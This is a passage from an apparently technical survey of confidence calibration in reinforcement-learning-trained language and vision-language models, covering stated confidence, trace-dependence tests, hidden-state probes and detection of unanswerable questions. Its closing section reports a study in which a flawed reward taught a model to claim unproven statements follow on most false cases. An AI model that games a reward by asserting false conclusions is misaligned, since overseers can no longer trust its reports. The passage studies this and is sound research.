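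Their alternative, CREDO, computes confidence from the probabilities of two reserved tokens, H and L, instead of having the model write a number. The confidence is H's share of the two tokens' combined probability at the end of the response, much as P(True) uses "yes" and "no". Because the confidence is computed and not sampled, training can directly reduce its squared distance from a target. The target mixes the correctness of the response with the success rate of its group, as in DCPO, but the squared error removes DCPO's bias. In the earlier example, where 60% of the responses are right and DCPO favours stating 80%, squared error is lowest at the mean of the targets, which is the correct 60%.

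In one run on mathematics, CREDO reached an accuracy of 75.3%, an AUROC of 0.933 and an ECE of 0.094. Its finer scale also gives engineers more control over which answers to accept, with 372 usable thresholds on mathematics compared with 15 for RLCR. However, users who receive only text cannot see this confidence unless the provider reports it.

A second analysis by Fan and colleagues is more relevant to what models learn from a confidence reward. Without retraining the other models, they replaced each one's stated confidence with the probability-weighted average of the numbers it might have written. The table gives AUROC for both the stated and the averaged confidence.

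| Model | Mathematics, written | Mathematics, averaged | Code, written | Code, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.644 | 0.765 | 0.690 | 0.782 |
| Plain GRPO | 0.775 | 0.864 | 0.753 | 0.833 |
| RLCR | 0.831 | 0.852 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| DCPO | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.776 | 0.849 |

When confidence is averaged over the digit probabilities, plain GRPO separates right from wrong answers about as well as RLCR and DCPO, the two methods that reward confidence. Most of the advantage of RLCR and DCPO in discrimination therefore came from putting into the written confidence information that was already in plain GRPO's digit probabilities. Damani and colleagues found a similar pattern on HotpotQA, where the plain RLVR model's answer probability had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence. On mathematics, where the model reasons at length before answering,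 answer probability was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52.

Applying the same method to a VLM would take little compute, because it needs only the probabilities of the confidence tokens in responses the model has already written. Using it to compare plain GRPO with VL-Calibration would show whether the visual target gives the model new information about its errors or only makes its stated confidence reflect information it already had.

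## Tests of whether stated confidence depends on the reasoning

A VLM that has learned how often it succeeds on each kind of question can score well on ECE without checking any of its answers. To detect this, researchers alter the reasoning or the answer that comes before the stated confidence and measure whether the confidence changes. These tests suggest that stated confidence depends only weakly on the reasoning, and that VL-Calibration training did not fix this. However, a model that assesses its answers well would also fail some of these tests.

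AUROC can mislead in the same way, as the earlier example of colour and counting questions showed. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model gives every response to a question the same confidence. The model's AUROC is 0.9 when responses to an easy question and a hard question are pooled, but 0.5 within each question.

One test changes the evidence while keeping the question fixed, for example by replacing a right answer with a wrong one. The model's confidence should fall if the model assesses the answer, but will not change if that confidence only repeats a success rate for the question.

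### Swapping the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, gave text-only models the same question with different answers and compared the probabilities of each confidence value. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two distributions $P$ and $Q$ match:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

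For Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the values clustered near zero, which Seo and colleagues take to mean that confidence is nearly independent of the answer. Some values should be near zero anyway, because two wrong answers should get the same low confidence. If one of five candidate answers is right, six of the ten possible pairs contain two wrong ones. But the models' AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.56, so their confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

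Seo and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 1,000 to 2,000 trivia questions, each paired with a right and a wrong answer. The training rewarded higher confidence in the right answer and pushed the two confidences to add up to 100%. Gemma's AUROC on trivia rose from 0.53 to 0.77 and its ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.062, while accuracy rose by only about a point. On logic questions, which were not in the training data, AUROC reached only 0.58.

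Another experiment seems to show the opposite. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) took answers in which Gemma 3 27B had high confidence and replaced the answer tokens' activations with averages from other questions. The model's stated confidence fell to the lowest level. The two findings are compatible if confidence depends on having an intelligible answer but not on whether that answer is right. Answer-swapping experiments in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) support this explanation by showing that the parts of a model that produce inflated confidence respond to the answer largely regardless of its correctness. Models may also differ, since Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

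### Three tests on a VLM before and after calibration training

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind C3RL, extended these tests to the whole reasoning trace. It compared Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct to a copy trained with VL-Calibration, which rewards separate confidence scores for the image description and the reasoning.

The first test replaces one part of the response and leaves the rest unchanged. The table gives the share of comparisons in which confidence barely changed, defined as a JSD of at most 0.1. The ranges cover four mathematics benchmarks.

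| Part replaced | Starting checkpoint | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that calibration training made confidence depend less on the trace. The effect for the image description was much smaller in the 8B model, where the share rose from 64–73% to 70–79%.

The result for image descriptions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model that wrote the replacements was instructed to keep them consistent with the image and preserve the final answer. Two accurate descriptions of the same image should lead to the same confidence, so the higher share could mean that training made the trained model less sensitive to wording.

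The measurement also differs between the two models. The starting checkpoint gives one confidence score, whereas VL-Calibration gives two, and Yang and colleagues average the JSDs of those two scores. If a new description produces a JSD of 0.18 for visual confidence and 0 for reasoning confidence, the average is 0.09, which counts as barely changed.

The threshold can also miss large changes. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of writing 9 and a 20% chance of writing 1, and a replacement makes the two equally likely. Its average confidence falls from 74% to 50%, but the JSD is only 0.07.

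The second test hides part or all of the trace from the tokens that produce the confidence, but leaves the answer visible. In both models, confidence fell modestly as the hidden share rose to 75%, then went back up when the whole trace was hidden. Yang and colleagues argue that confidence would have kept falling if the models had relied on the trace.

The rise may have other explanations. Hiding a random 75% of the tokens leaves disconnected fragments, which might lower confidence because they look unlike normal text, whereas hiding all of them leaves the familiar format of an image, a question and an answer.

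Information about the trace might also affect the stated confidence despite the mask. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence just after the answer and retrieves it later. Blocking direct attention from the final confidence position to the question and answer had no more effect than a control. If a VLM works the same way, the activations around its answer could already hold an assessment of the trace. A mask applied only after the model computes those activations would not remove that assessment.

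The third test uses the model's own expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These appeared at least once in 22.5% of the starting checkpoint's traces and 57.2% of the VL-Calibration model's. Yang and colleagues cut each trace just before the expression and again at the end of the sentence containing it, and at both points asked for the model's confidence in the same final answer. Confidence changed by at most 2 points in 78.5% of cases for the starting checkpoint and 49.0% for the VL-Calibration model. Neither model's confidence fell consistently after it expressed doubt.

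By this measure, confidence was more responsive after calibration training, but it did not move in a consistent direction. A good assessor's confidence would also sometimes rise after a hesitation. If a model writes "wait" and corrects a misread angle, the corrected trace supports its final answer better, so confidence in that answer should rise. Sorting the hesitations by whether they fixed or introduced an error would improve the test.

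### The two trajectory-grounding scores

Yang and colleagues turn the tests into two trajectory-grounding scores, using their term for the trace. Both start from the average confidence over the values the model might write:

$$\mu(C\mid\tau) = \sum_{c=0}^{10}\frac{c}{10}\,P(C=c\mid\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the trace and $C$ the stated confidence from 0 to 10.

The *own-trace score*, which they call TGS-self, is the average difference in confidence between seeing the model's own trace and having it fully hidden:

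$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(C\mid\tau) - \mu(C\mid\tau_{\text{masked}})\bigr].$$

The *paired-trace score*, or TGS-pair, compares a good trace with a copy that contains one planted error. For an error in the image description, let $v^{+}$ be the good description and $v^{-}$ the copy with the error. With the same reasoning $r$ and answer $a$ in both, the score is

$$\text{TGS-pair}_{\text{vis}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(C\mid v^{+},r,a) - \mu(C\mid v^{-},r,a)\bigr].$$

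The scores for reasoning errors and answer errors have the same form, and the overall score is the average of all three. Qwen2.5-VL-72B generated the good traces after being given the correct answers. A smaller model then changed one visual detail or one reasoning step, and a simple rule generated the wrong answers. The test set has 18,295 items from ten benchmarks.

| Measure | 4B, before | 4B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
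|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.432 | 0.116 | 0.402 | 0.081 |
| AUROC | 0.537 | 0.764 | 0.561 | 0.768 |
| Own-trace score | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.079 | −0.018 |
| Paired-trace score | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.065 |

Calibration training improved ECE and AUROC but neither trace score. The 4B model's own-trace score after training is not distinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.037 to 0.013), and the fall in its paired-trace score is within the uncertainty. The 8B model's own-trace score is slightly below zero (−0.029 to −0.005).

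The table probably overstates the improvement in ECE and AUROC. Yang and colleagues copied those figures from the VL-Calibration paper, whose results for the starting checkpoints contain errors. A separate comparison in their paper lists the 8B starting checkpoint with an ECE of 0.275 and an AUROC of 0.664, much better than the 0.402 and 0.561 in the main results.

The paired-trace scores are the best evidence that confidence depends only weakly on the trace, but a model with a single confidence number could judge its answers perfectly and still average only 0.33. The planted errors in the description and reasoning leave the right answer in place, so the probability that the answer is right need not fall. Such a model could therefore score 0 on those pairs and 1 on the answer pairs. VL-Calibration's separate confidence scores should fall in all three cases, so its ideal average is higher.

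Some of the planted errors are also hard to notice. Shown the good and bad versions side by side, InternVL3.5-8B identified the faulty one in 72% to 76% of pairs, about what it would score if it spotted half the errors and guessed on the rest. Even so, scores of 0.05 to 0.08 are low, especially because a wrong answer alone should lower confidence.

### What a negative own-trace score means

Yang and colleagues interpret a negative own-trace score as "anti-grounding", meaning that the trace affects confidence in the wrong direction. The analysis below uses their published figures but is not theirs. It suggests that the score does not measure how well a model reads its trace.

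Suppose a model gets five of ten answers right. Without the trace, it gives each answer 50% confidence. With the trace, it gives 90% to the right answers and 10% to the wrong ones. Reading the trace raises AUROC from 0.5 to 1, but average confidence stays at 50%, so the own-trace score is zero. In general, if $x$ is the image and question, $a$ the answer and $z$ its correctness,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(z=1\mid x,a,\tau)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(z=1\mid x,a)\bigr].$$

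If a model is calibrated both with and without its trace, both sides equal its accuracy, so its own-trace score is zero however much it uses the trace.

A negative score could be a good sign. If a model is overconfident when it sees only the answer, reading a flawed trace should lower its confidence. The score should then be most negative on hard benchmarks, where more traces contain mistakes. The table shows a test of this prediction for the 4B VL-Calibration model, using accuracies from Xiao and colleagues.

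| Benchmark | Accuracy | Own-trace score | Paired-trace score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 48.3% | −0.081 | 0.082 |
| MMMU-Pro | 45.8% | +0.040 | 0.059 |
| A-OKVQA | 87.5% | +0.067 | 0.035 |

MathVision and A-OKVQA fit the prediction, but MMMU-Pro does not, because seeing the trace raised confidence there even though it is the hardest of the ten benchmarks. Across all ten, the correlation between accuracy and the own-trace score is only about 0.3 at both model sizes, so difficulty explains little of the variation in that score. Subject may matter more, since A-OKVQA and MMMU-Pro often require outside knowledge and have the two highest own-trace scores at both sizes, while the other benchmarks are mostly mathematics, science and logic.

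The paired-trace scores are stronger evidence against the "anti-grounding" interpretation. The VL-Calibration models tend to be better at telling good traces from bad ones on benchmarks where their own-trace scores are lower. Across the ten benchmarks, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.66 for the 4B model and −0.79 for the 8B model, and MathVision has the lowest own-trace score and the highest paired-trace score at 4B. If a negative own-trace score meant that a model misread its traces, the correlation should be positive. However, ten benchmarks are few, and both scores could depend on a third factor, such as how close confidence already is to 100%.

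Comparing AUROC with the reasoning trace visible and hidden would be a better test than comparing average confidence. If AUROC fell when the trace was hidden, that would show the trace had helped the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### How a model could reach an AUROC of 0.764 without its trace

A VLM could ignore its reasoning trace and still judge how hard each question is. The reported AUROC of 0.764 is an average of scores computed separately for each benchmark, so, as with RLCR, a model could not reach it by learning only one success rate per benchmark. It would have to tell easy questions from hard ones within a benchmark.

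Before a text-only model answers, its activations contain enough information to predict well whether the answer will be correct. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes on activations from before the first word of the response. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe predicted success on mathematics questions with an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a model that used only word frequencies and 0.61 for question length. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found that similar probes trained on trivia also worked on other knowledge questions and predicted success better than the models' stated predictions.

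Question difficulty may be less informative for models that reason at length. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, the linear probe's AUROC for gpt-oss-20b fell from 0.78 on the low reasoning setting to 0.64 on the high setting, although a non-linear probe still reached 0.76.

The image and question can provide similar information in VLMs. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G et al., 2026) used activations from before the response to predict whether eight VLMs would hallucinate, with an average AUROC of 0.87. That figure is not directly comparable to 0.764 because it pools questions from six benchmarks, so a probe can score higher by recognising the benchmark. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, features from the vision encoder alone gave 0.79. The encoder had not processed the question, so part of the signal probably came from the kind of image.

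VL-Calibration's weaker results on other tasks also suggest that it learned to judge familiar kinds of questions. On MM-Vet and GQA, two broader tests of visual understanding, training changed AUROC by −0.010 to +0.012 across both model sizes. The 8B model's paired-trace score on GQA fell from 0.145 to 0.011. If training had taught the models to check their answers, some of the gain in AUROC should have carried over to these tests.

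Xiao and colleagues have some evidence that VL-Calibration's visual confidence tracks whether the model has read the image correctly. They labelled responses to 1,000 problems by hand and found that the trained model had lower visual confidence when it had misread the image. However, images that the model misreads are probably harder on average, so it could have lowered its confidence because the image was hard, without checking its description.

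Comparing several responses to the same question would separate these explanations. Zhou and colleagues did this with five reasoning models on mathematics and science questions without images, using four measures of certainty based on token probabilities. In all 20 combinations of model and measure, certainty was better at identifying questions the model often got right than at distinguishing right from wrong responses to the same question. For gpt-oss-20b, the AUROC for distinguishing responses to the same question was close to chance.

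The same comparison would show what VL-Calibration's stated confidence measures. If its AUROC within questions is close to 0.5, the 0.764 comes from judging the image and question. If it is well above 0.5, hiding the reasoning trace would show how much of the excess comes from the reasoning and how much from the answer.

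## Confidence read from a model's internal states after reinforcement learning

A model that states 100% confidence in every answer may have lost all information about its errors, or its activations may still contain information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Hidden-state probes help distinguish these cases because they read the activations instead of the output text. In VLMs trained with plain RLVR, probes separate right answers from wrong ones very well on data like their own training data, so the activations still contain this information. The probes do much worse on new datasets, where some of their success comes from detecting the kinds of question the model often gets wrong. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning changes the amount of information, because few studies probe the same model at several points in training.

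### Probing two medical models

The most direct test in VLMs comes from Xie and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct and MedGemma 1.5-4B with plain RLVR on 4,919 questions about 450 medical images from SLAKE. Test accuracy rose by about 20 points in both models, to 63.9% for Qwen and 67.7% for MedGemma. They then froze both models and estimated confidence for the same answers in several ways, so the differences in AUROC between these signals are not due to differences in accuracy.

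Three of these signals are probes. SAPLMA, the small network described earlier, reads the model's state at the last token of the finished response. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced it to classify statements as true or false. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth so that it could not rely on one topic's facts (*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, 2025). BICR (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, *Grounded or Guessing?*, 2026) reads the model's state before it answers. DualRead (Xie and colleagues) reads states before and after the answer.

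The table gives AUROC on SLAKE and the average over six other medical datasets.

| Signal | Qwen, SLAKE | Qwen, other datasets | MedGemma, SLAKE | MedGemma, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.535 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.502 |
| P(True) | 0.609 | 0.555 | 0.574 | 0.594 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 0.831 | – | 0.740 | – |
| BICR | 0.934 | 0.644 | 0.930 | 0.635 |
| SAPLMA | 0.942 | 0.697 | 0.942 | 0.687 |
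| DualRead | 0.952 | 0.666 | 0.947 | 0.647 |

On SLAKE, the activations contain information about errors that is missing from the stated confidence. DualRead's ECE for Qwen was also lower, at 0.031 compared with 0.359 for stated confidence. Copies of the models trained with methods that reward stated confidence (RLCR, DCPO or VL-Calibration) reached an AUROC of only 0.75 to 0.85.

The advantage shrinks on other datasets, where the older SAPLMA probe does better than DualRead. Xie and colleagues measured agreement on only one of the six datasets, VQA-RAD. For Qwen, agreement had an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.728 for DualRead. For MedGemma, DualRead scored slightly higher, at 0.756 compared with 0.739 for agreement.

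### How DualRead works

DualRead runs the finished response back through the frozen model once and takes activations from the last layer. It combines three readings:

1. The *pre-answer reading* uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A small neural network turns it into the log-odds that the answer will be right.
2. The *post-answer reading* uses the activation at the token that closes the answer. A linear probe turns it into a second log-odds.
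3. The *visual correction* compares the answer with the image and adjusts the second log-odds up or down.

For the visual correction, DualRead averages the activations of the answer's tokens into one vector and measures the cosine similarity $s$ between that vector and each image token's activation. It then averages the image tokens' activations, weighting each one in proportion to $e^{s/0.1}$, so a token with a similarity of 0.3 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with 0.1. Another linear probe takes this weighted average and its differences from the answer vector as input.

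Temperature scaling turns the two log-odds into probabilities $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$, and DualRead averages them on the log-odds scale:

$$p = \sigma\!\left[\tfrac12\log\frac{p_{\text{pre}}}{1-p_{\text{pre}}} + \tfrac12\log\frac{p_{\text{post}}}{1-p_{\text{post}}}\right].$$

If the first reading gives 90% and the second 50%, the result is 75%.

Ablations show that most of the method's discrimination is available before the model answers. For Qwen, the pre-answer reading alone had an AUROC of 0.926. The post-answer reading alone had an AUROC of 0.928, which rose to 0.947 with the visual correction. Combining all three gave 0.952.

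An estimate of how hard the image and question are could therefore produce most of this result, without any assessment of the particular answer. The activation before the answer might also contain the answer the model is about to give, which is more likely with short answers like these. The test uses only one answer per question, so it cannot distinguish an estimate of difficulty from an assessment of the answer.

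### How much comes from the kind of question

The datasets mix closed questions, which have fixed choices such as yes or no, with open ones, which the models get wrong more often. A rule that gives every closed question the same high confidence and every open question the same low confidence has an AUROC of

$$\frac{1 + r - w}{2},$$

where $r$ is the share of right answers that are to closed questions and $w$ is the same share for wrong answers. On VQA-RAD, $r$ is 86.3% and $w$ is 39.5% for the trained Qwen model, so the rule scores 0.73 without looking at an image or an answer. The table compares the rule, calculated from the published accuracies, with DualRead.

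| Dataset | Model | Question-type rule | DualRead, all questions | DualRead, open only | DualRead, closed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | Qwen | 0.66 | 0.952 | 0.973 | 0.841 |
| SLAKE | MedGemma | 0.63 | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.851 |
| VQA-RAD | Qwen | 0.73 | 0.731 | 0.554 | 0.641 |
| VQA-RAD | MedGemma | 0.77 | 0.754 | 0.640 | 0.617 |

On VQA-RAD, the rule does as well as DualRead or slightly better. Within each question type, DualRead is only modestly better than chance. DualRead's overall score on VQA-RAD is therefore weak evidence that it detects individual errors.

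Question type explains much less on SLAKE, where DualRead also works well within each type. But SLAKE repeats many questions across images, and Xie and colleagues trained the probes on marked answers from the same dataset, so the probes could have learned success rates for much narrower kinds of question, such as those about organ size. The test images were separate from those used for fitting, so the probes couldn't have relied on memorised images, but they could still have memorised how often the model gets a repeated question wrong.

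Text models have a similar problem. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes for reasoning failures scored below a simple length-based rule in all 20 runs of one evaluation. A probe's high AUROC means little without a comparison to such rules.

Three of the six other medical datasets give four options for every question, so a method cannot gain from telling open questions from closed ones. DualRead's AUROC on these three was 0.52 to 0.67. P(True), which needs no marked answers for training, beat DualRead in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, reaching 0.79 for Qwen on OmniMedVQA. P(True)'s average in the first table is low because, for Qwen, it ranked answers worse than chance on VQA-RAD and PathVQA, the two largest datasets that mix question types.

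A probe may fail on new data even when the model's activations contain the information it was trained to find. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes trained on trivia stayed near chance on grade-school mathematics, no matter how many trivia examples they were trained on. But Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on mathematics, and these predicted success well. Models may encode likely success in different directions of their activations for different tasks, so a probe fitted to one task would miss the others.

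### Swapping the image for another real one

Xie and colleagues' image-replacement test, *CCG-AUC* (counterfactual confidence grounding AUC), rules out explanations based on the question alone. It uses the pairs of real images, described earlier, in which the model was right about the original and wrong about the replacement. If $c_i$ is the confidence with the original image and $c_i'$ the confidence with the replacement, the score over $n$ pairs is

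$$\text{CCG-AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(c_i - c_i'), \qquad \varphi(d) = \begin{cases}1 & d > 0\\ \tfrac12 & d = 0\\ 0 & d < 0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose confidence falls from 90% to 40% in one pair, rises from 80% to 85% in a second, stays at 70% in a third, and falls from 60% to 20% in a fourth. The pairs score 1, 0, 0.5 and 1, so CCG-AUC is their average, 0.625. Confidence that doesn't depend on the image scores 0.5.

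The main version lets the model change its answer when the image changes. A strict version keeps only the pairs in which the model gives the same answer for both images, so the wording of the answer cannot reveal which image is which. The SLAKE test set provided about 110 pairs for the main version and about 75 for the strict one.

| Signal | Qwen | Qwen, strict | MedGemma | MedGemma, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
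| Stated confidence | 0.516 | 0.507 | 0.503 | 0.504 |
| P(True) | 0.580 | 0.533 | 0.634 | 0.678 |
| BICR | 0.723 | 0.705 | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| SAPLMA | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| DualRead | 0.784 | 0.738 | 0.819 | 0.786 |

Stated confidence has a score near 0.5 mostly because it is nearly always 100%, so almost every pair is tied. The result therefore adds little to the earlier finding that stated confidence had collapsed.

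All three probes scored well above 0.5 on both versions. A probe that had learned only a success rate for each question would score 0.5, so their confidence must depend on the image. With about 75 pairs, the sampling error is around 5 percentage points, so the test does not establish that DualRead is better than the other two.

A probe can depend on the image without checking the answer against it. For Qwen, the pre-answer reading alone scored 0.733 on the main version, so a probe can pass without access to the finished answer. The replacement image must come with the same question and a different correct answer, but it can show a different organ or come from a different type of scan. If a brain scan replaces a chest X-ray, a probe could pass because it has learned that the model does worse on brain scans. Choosing replacements that show the same organ in the same type of scan would make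 the test harder to pass this way.

Outside SLAKE, too few pairs remain for a useful test. The strict VQA-RAD results are consistent with about four pairs per training run. For example, two runs at 0.5 and one at 0.25 would average 0.417, which matches DualRead's result there.

### BICR's training on black images

BICR uses an altered image during the probe's training, and needs only the real image afterwards. Khanmohammadi and colleagues record the model's activation at the last token of the prompt twice, once with the real image and once with a black rectangle of the same size. A small network $f$ gives a confidence for each, $\hat p$ for the real image and $\hat p_{\text{black}}$ for the black one. The training loss adds three parts:

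$$L = L_{\text{correct}} + \beta L_{\text{Brier}} + \lambda L_{\text{rank}}.$$

The first is the log score for predicting whether the answer is right, and the second is the Brier score. The third applies only to questions that the model answered correctly, and averages

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - (\hat p - \hat p_{\text{black}})\bigr).$$

The penalty disappears once confidence with the real image is at least $\gamma$ higher than confidence without it. With $\gamma = 0.2$, if confidence is 80% with the real image and 70% without it, the penalty is 0.1. This pushes the probe to treat reliance on the image as a sign of reliability.

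Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the probes on 20,000 questions about everyday images from GQA and tested them on seven sources, including medical images and financial charts. The table gives averages over five released VLMs.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.557 | 0.380 |
| Stated confidence, asked for afterwards | 0.656 | 0.275 |
| SAPLMA | 0.729 | 0.122 |
| Probe before the answer, no black images | 0.766 | 0.093 |
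| BICR | 0.786 | 0.071 |

The black images improve AUROC slightly. BICR scores 0.020 higher than a probe with the same design trained only to predict correctness. In a separate ablation, removing the ranking penalty lowered AUROC by 0.033. Xie and colleagues found no benefit over SAPLMA on medical questions, on SLAKE or the other datasets.

These AUROCs pool answers from all seven sources. Pooling probably helps the trained probes most, because their input activations reflect the type of image and question.

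The five VLMs also had different training histories. BICR's AUROC was 0.801 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.764 for InternVL3.5-14B, both trained with reinforcement learning, and 0.789 for LLaVA-NeXT-13B, which was not. Probes work on widely used models after this training, but the models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### The same gap in models without RLVR

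A mismatch between internal and stated confidence can occur without RLVR. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a 2024 model from before RLVR was common in VLMs, on 100 food photographs. Ferdous degraded the photographs in six ways, such as blur, glare and low light, at three levels each. The study uses "internal confidence" to mean the average probability of the answer's tokens, which is an output signal rather than a hidden-state probe.

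Qwen2-VL's mean stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition, and the AUROC of that confidence was usually near 0.5. Token probability had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98 in most of the conditions listed, but some of these figures are based on very few errors. The model got 99% of the clean photographs right, so token probability's AUROC of 0.92 there depends on where a single wrong answer ranks.

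On the darkest photographs, accuracy fell to 22%, while stated confidence fell by only about 3 points and token probability by about 6. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.62 on these photographs, with an interval that includes chance. Part of the accuracy drop may come from the prompt or the scoring. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) tested the same model at the same level of darkness, counted bare answers that weren't in the requested format, and found an accuracy of 60%.

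The follow-up study also varied the model's size and the precision of its weights. The table gives averages over the clean and degraded conditions.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, 16-bit weights | 90.4% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, 4-bit weights | 88.8% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 4-bit weights | 93.5% | 0.98 | 0.69 |

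At 4-bit precision, the larger model had a much better token-probability signal than the smaller one but only slightly better stated confidence, so the gap between the two signals was wider. Compressing the 2B model lowered its accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered the AUROC of its token probability by 0.15. Engineers who compress a model after reinforcement learning should therefore measure its confidence again, because the confidence signal can get much worse with little change in accuracy.

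### Detecting that a question has no answer

TRAPSBench tests whether VLMs recognise that a video does not contain enough evidence. Pramono and colleagues simulated 1,404 pairs of physical events. In one video of each pair, the outcome can be determined. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before an unpredictable event ends, or the question itself has no answer. Their score is

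$$\text{PECS} = \text{Acc}\times\max(0,\; A_{\text{unanswerable}} - A_{\text{answerable}}),$$

where Acc is accuracy on the answerable videos and each $A$ is the share of videos on which the model declines to answer. A model with 70% accuracy that declines 40% of the unanswerable videos and 5% of the others scores 0.245. One that always declines, or never does, scores zero.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of 16 VLMs, at 0.292, with a prompt that did not mention declining to answer. The best score rose to 0.568 when the prompt told models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, so a large part of the failure was in deciding to decline.

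Pramono and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B's activations to distinguish answerable from unanswerable cases. They trained each probe on one kind of case, such as hidden outcomes, and tested it on another, such as unpredictable ones. Over 12 such transfers, AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 and averaged 0.79. It averaged 0.77 when they kept only the unanswerable cases on which the model had given a definite answer. These figures are somewhat too high, because Pramono and colleagues used the test labels to choose the best of 37 layers for each transfer.

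The probes detect whether the evidence is sufficient to answer a question, which is narrower than detecting whether an answer is right. A definite answer to an unanswerable question is always unjustified, but a model can also misread a clear video, and the probes were not trained to detect that error.

To test whether this information can affect what the model does, Pramono and colleagues added the average difference between activations for unanswerable and answerable cases to the model's activations while it answered. With the prompt that allowed "I don't know", this raised the share of answerable videos that Qwen3-VL-8B declined from 11% to 54%. Subtracting the difference lowered the share of unanswerable videos it declined from 67% to 32%. With the ordinary prompt, adding the difference raised the share of answerable videos it declined only from 0% to 1%.

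The direction can therefore influence whether the model declines, but the prompt largely determines whether it changes the answer. In LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, the same intervention worked with both prompts, so this dependence on the prompt does not occur in all VLMs. Nobody has tested whether reinforcement learning caused it in Qwen.

### Following the information through training

In the medical experiments, the model's stated confidence seems to have been better before training than after. Qwen's average AUROC on the six other datasets fell from 0.696 before GRPO to 0.507 after it. The SAPLMA probe reached 0.697 on the trained model, but the similar scores don't by themselves show that it recovered all the information missing from the stated confidence.

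The two figures in that comparison were obtained differently. The first comes from the probabilities of the possible confidence values, and the second from the number the model wrote. Averaging over those probabilities might raise the trained model's AUROC, as it did in Fan and colleagues' text models, so some of Qwen's apparent loss may come from the change of method.

Xie and colleagues also fitted their probes only to the trained models. Their results show that the information exists after reinforcement learning, but it could have been stronger or weaker before. Fitting the same probe to checkpoints from before and after training would show whether it changed.

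Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, came closer to this design with OLMo-2-1B, a text model with 13 public checkpoints from its RLVR training. They took grade-school math problems that the model had solved, planted an arithmetic error in an early step of each solution, such as adding 3 to a number, and let the model continue. At each checkpoint, they trained a new probe to tell the altered solutions from the originals, using the activation at a number that depended on the altered step.

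The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across the 13 checkpoints with no clear trend, and results for two other kinds of planted error were similarly flat. The method could detect change at the final answer, where activations distinguished early from late checkpoints with an AUROC of 0.93. At the reasoning steps, they did so at near chance.

Reinforcement learning apparently left this model's information about planted errors intact. However, the first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so a change before then would not show up. Accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so this is a mild test compared with the medical models, which gained 20 points. A planted error may also be easier to detect than one the model makes itself, because it conflicts with what the model would have written.

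In a more extreme case, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used a deliberately flawed reward to train a 3-billion-parameter model on a text task: deciding whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model earned reward for claiming that the statement follows, even without a valid proof. When this claim earned more reward than trying to show the opposite, the model often learned to make it on more than 80% of the problems where it was false. A linear probe fitted before the reinforcement learning could still tell from the model's activations whether the statement followed.

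If a model always claims that the statement follows, it is right exactly when the statement does follow. A probe that detects whether the statement follows therefore also detects whether the model's answer is right. The model's answer was an artefact of the reward, but its internal states still contained the information needed to correct it.

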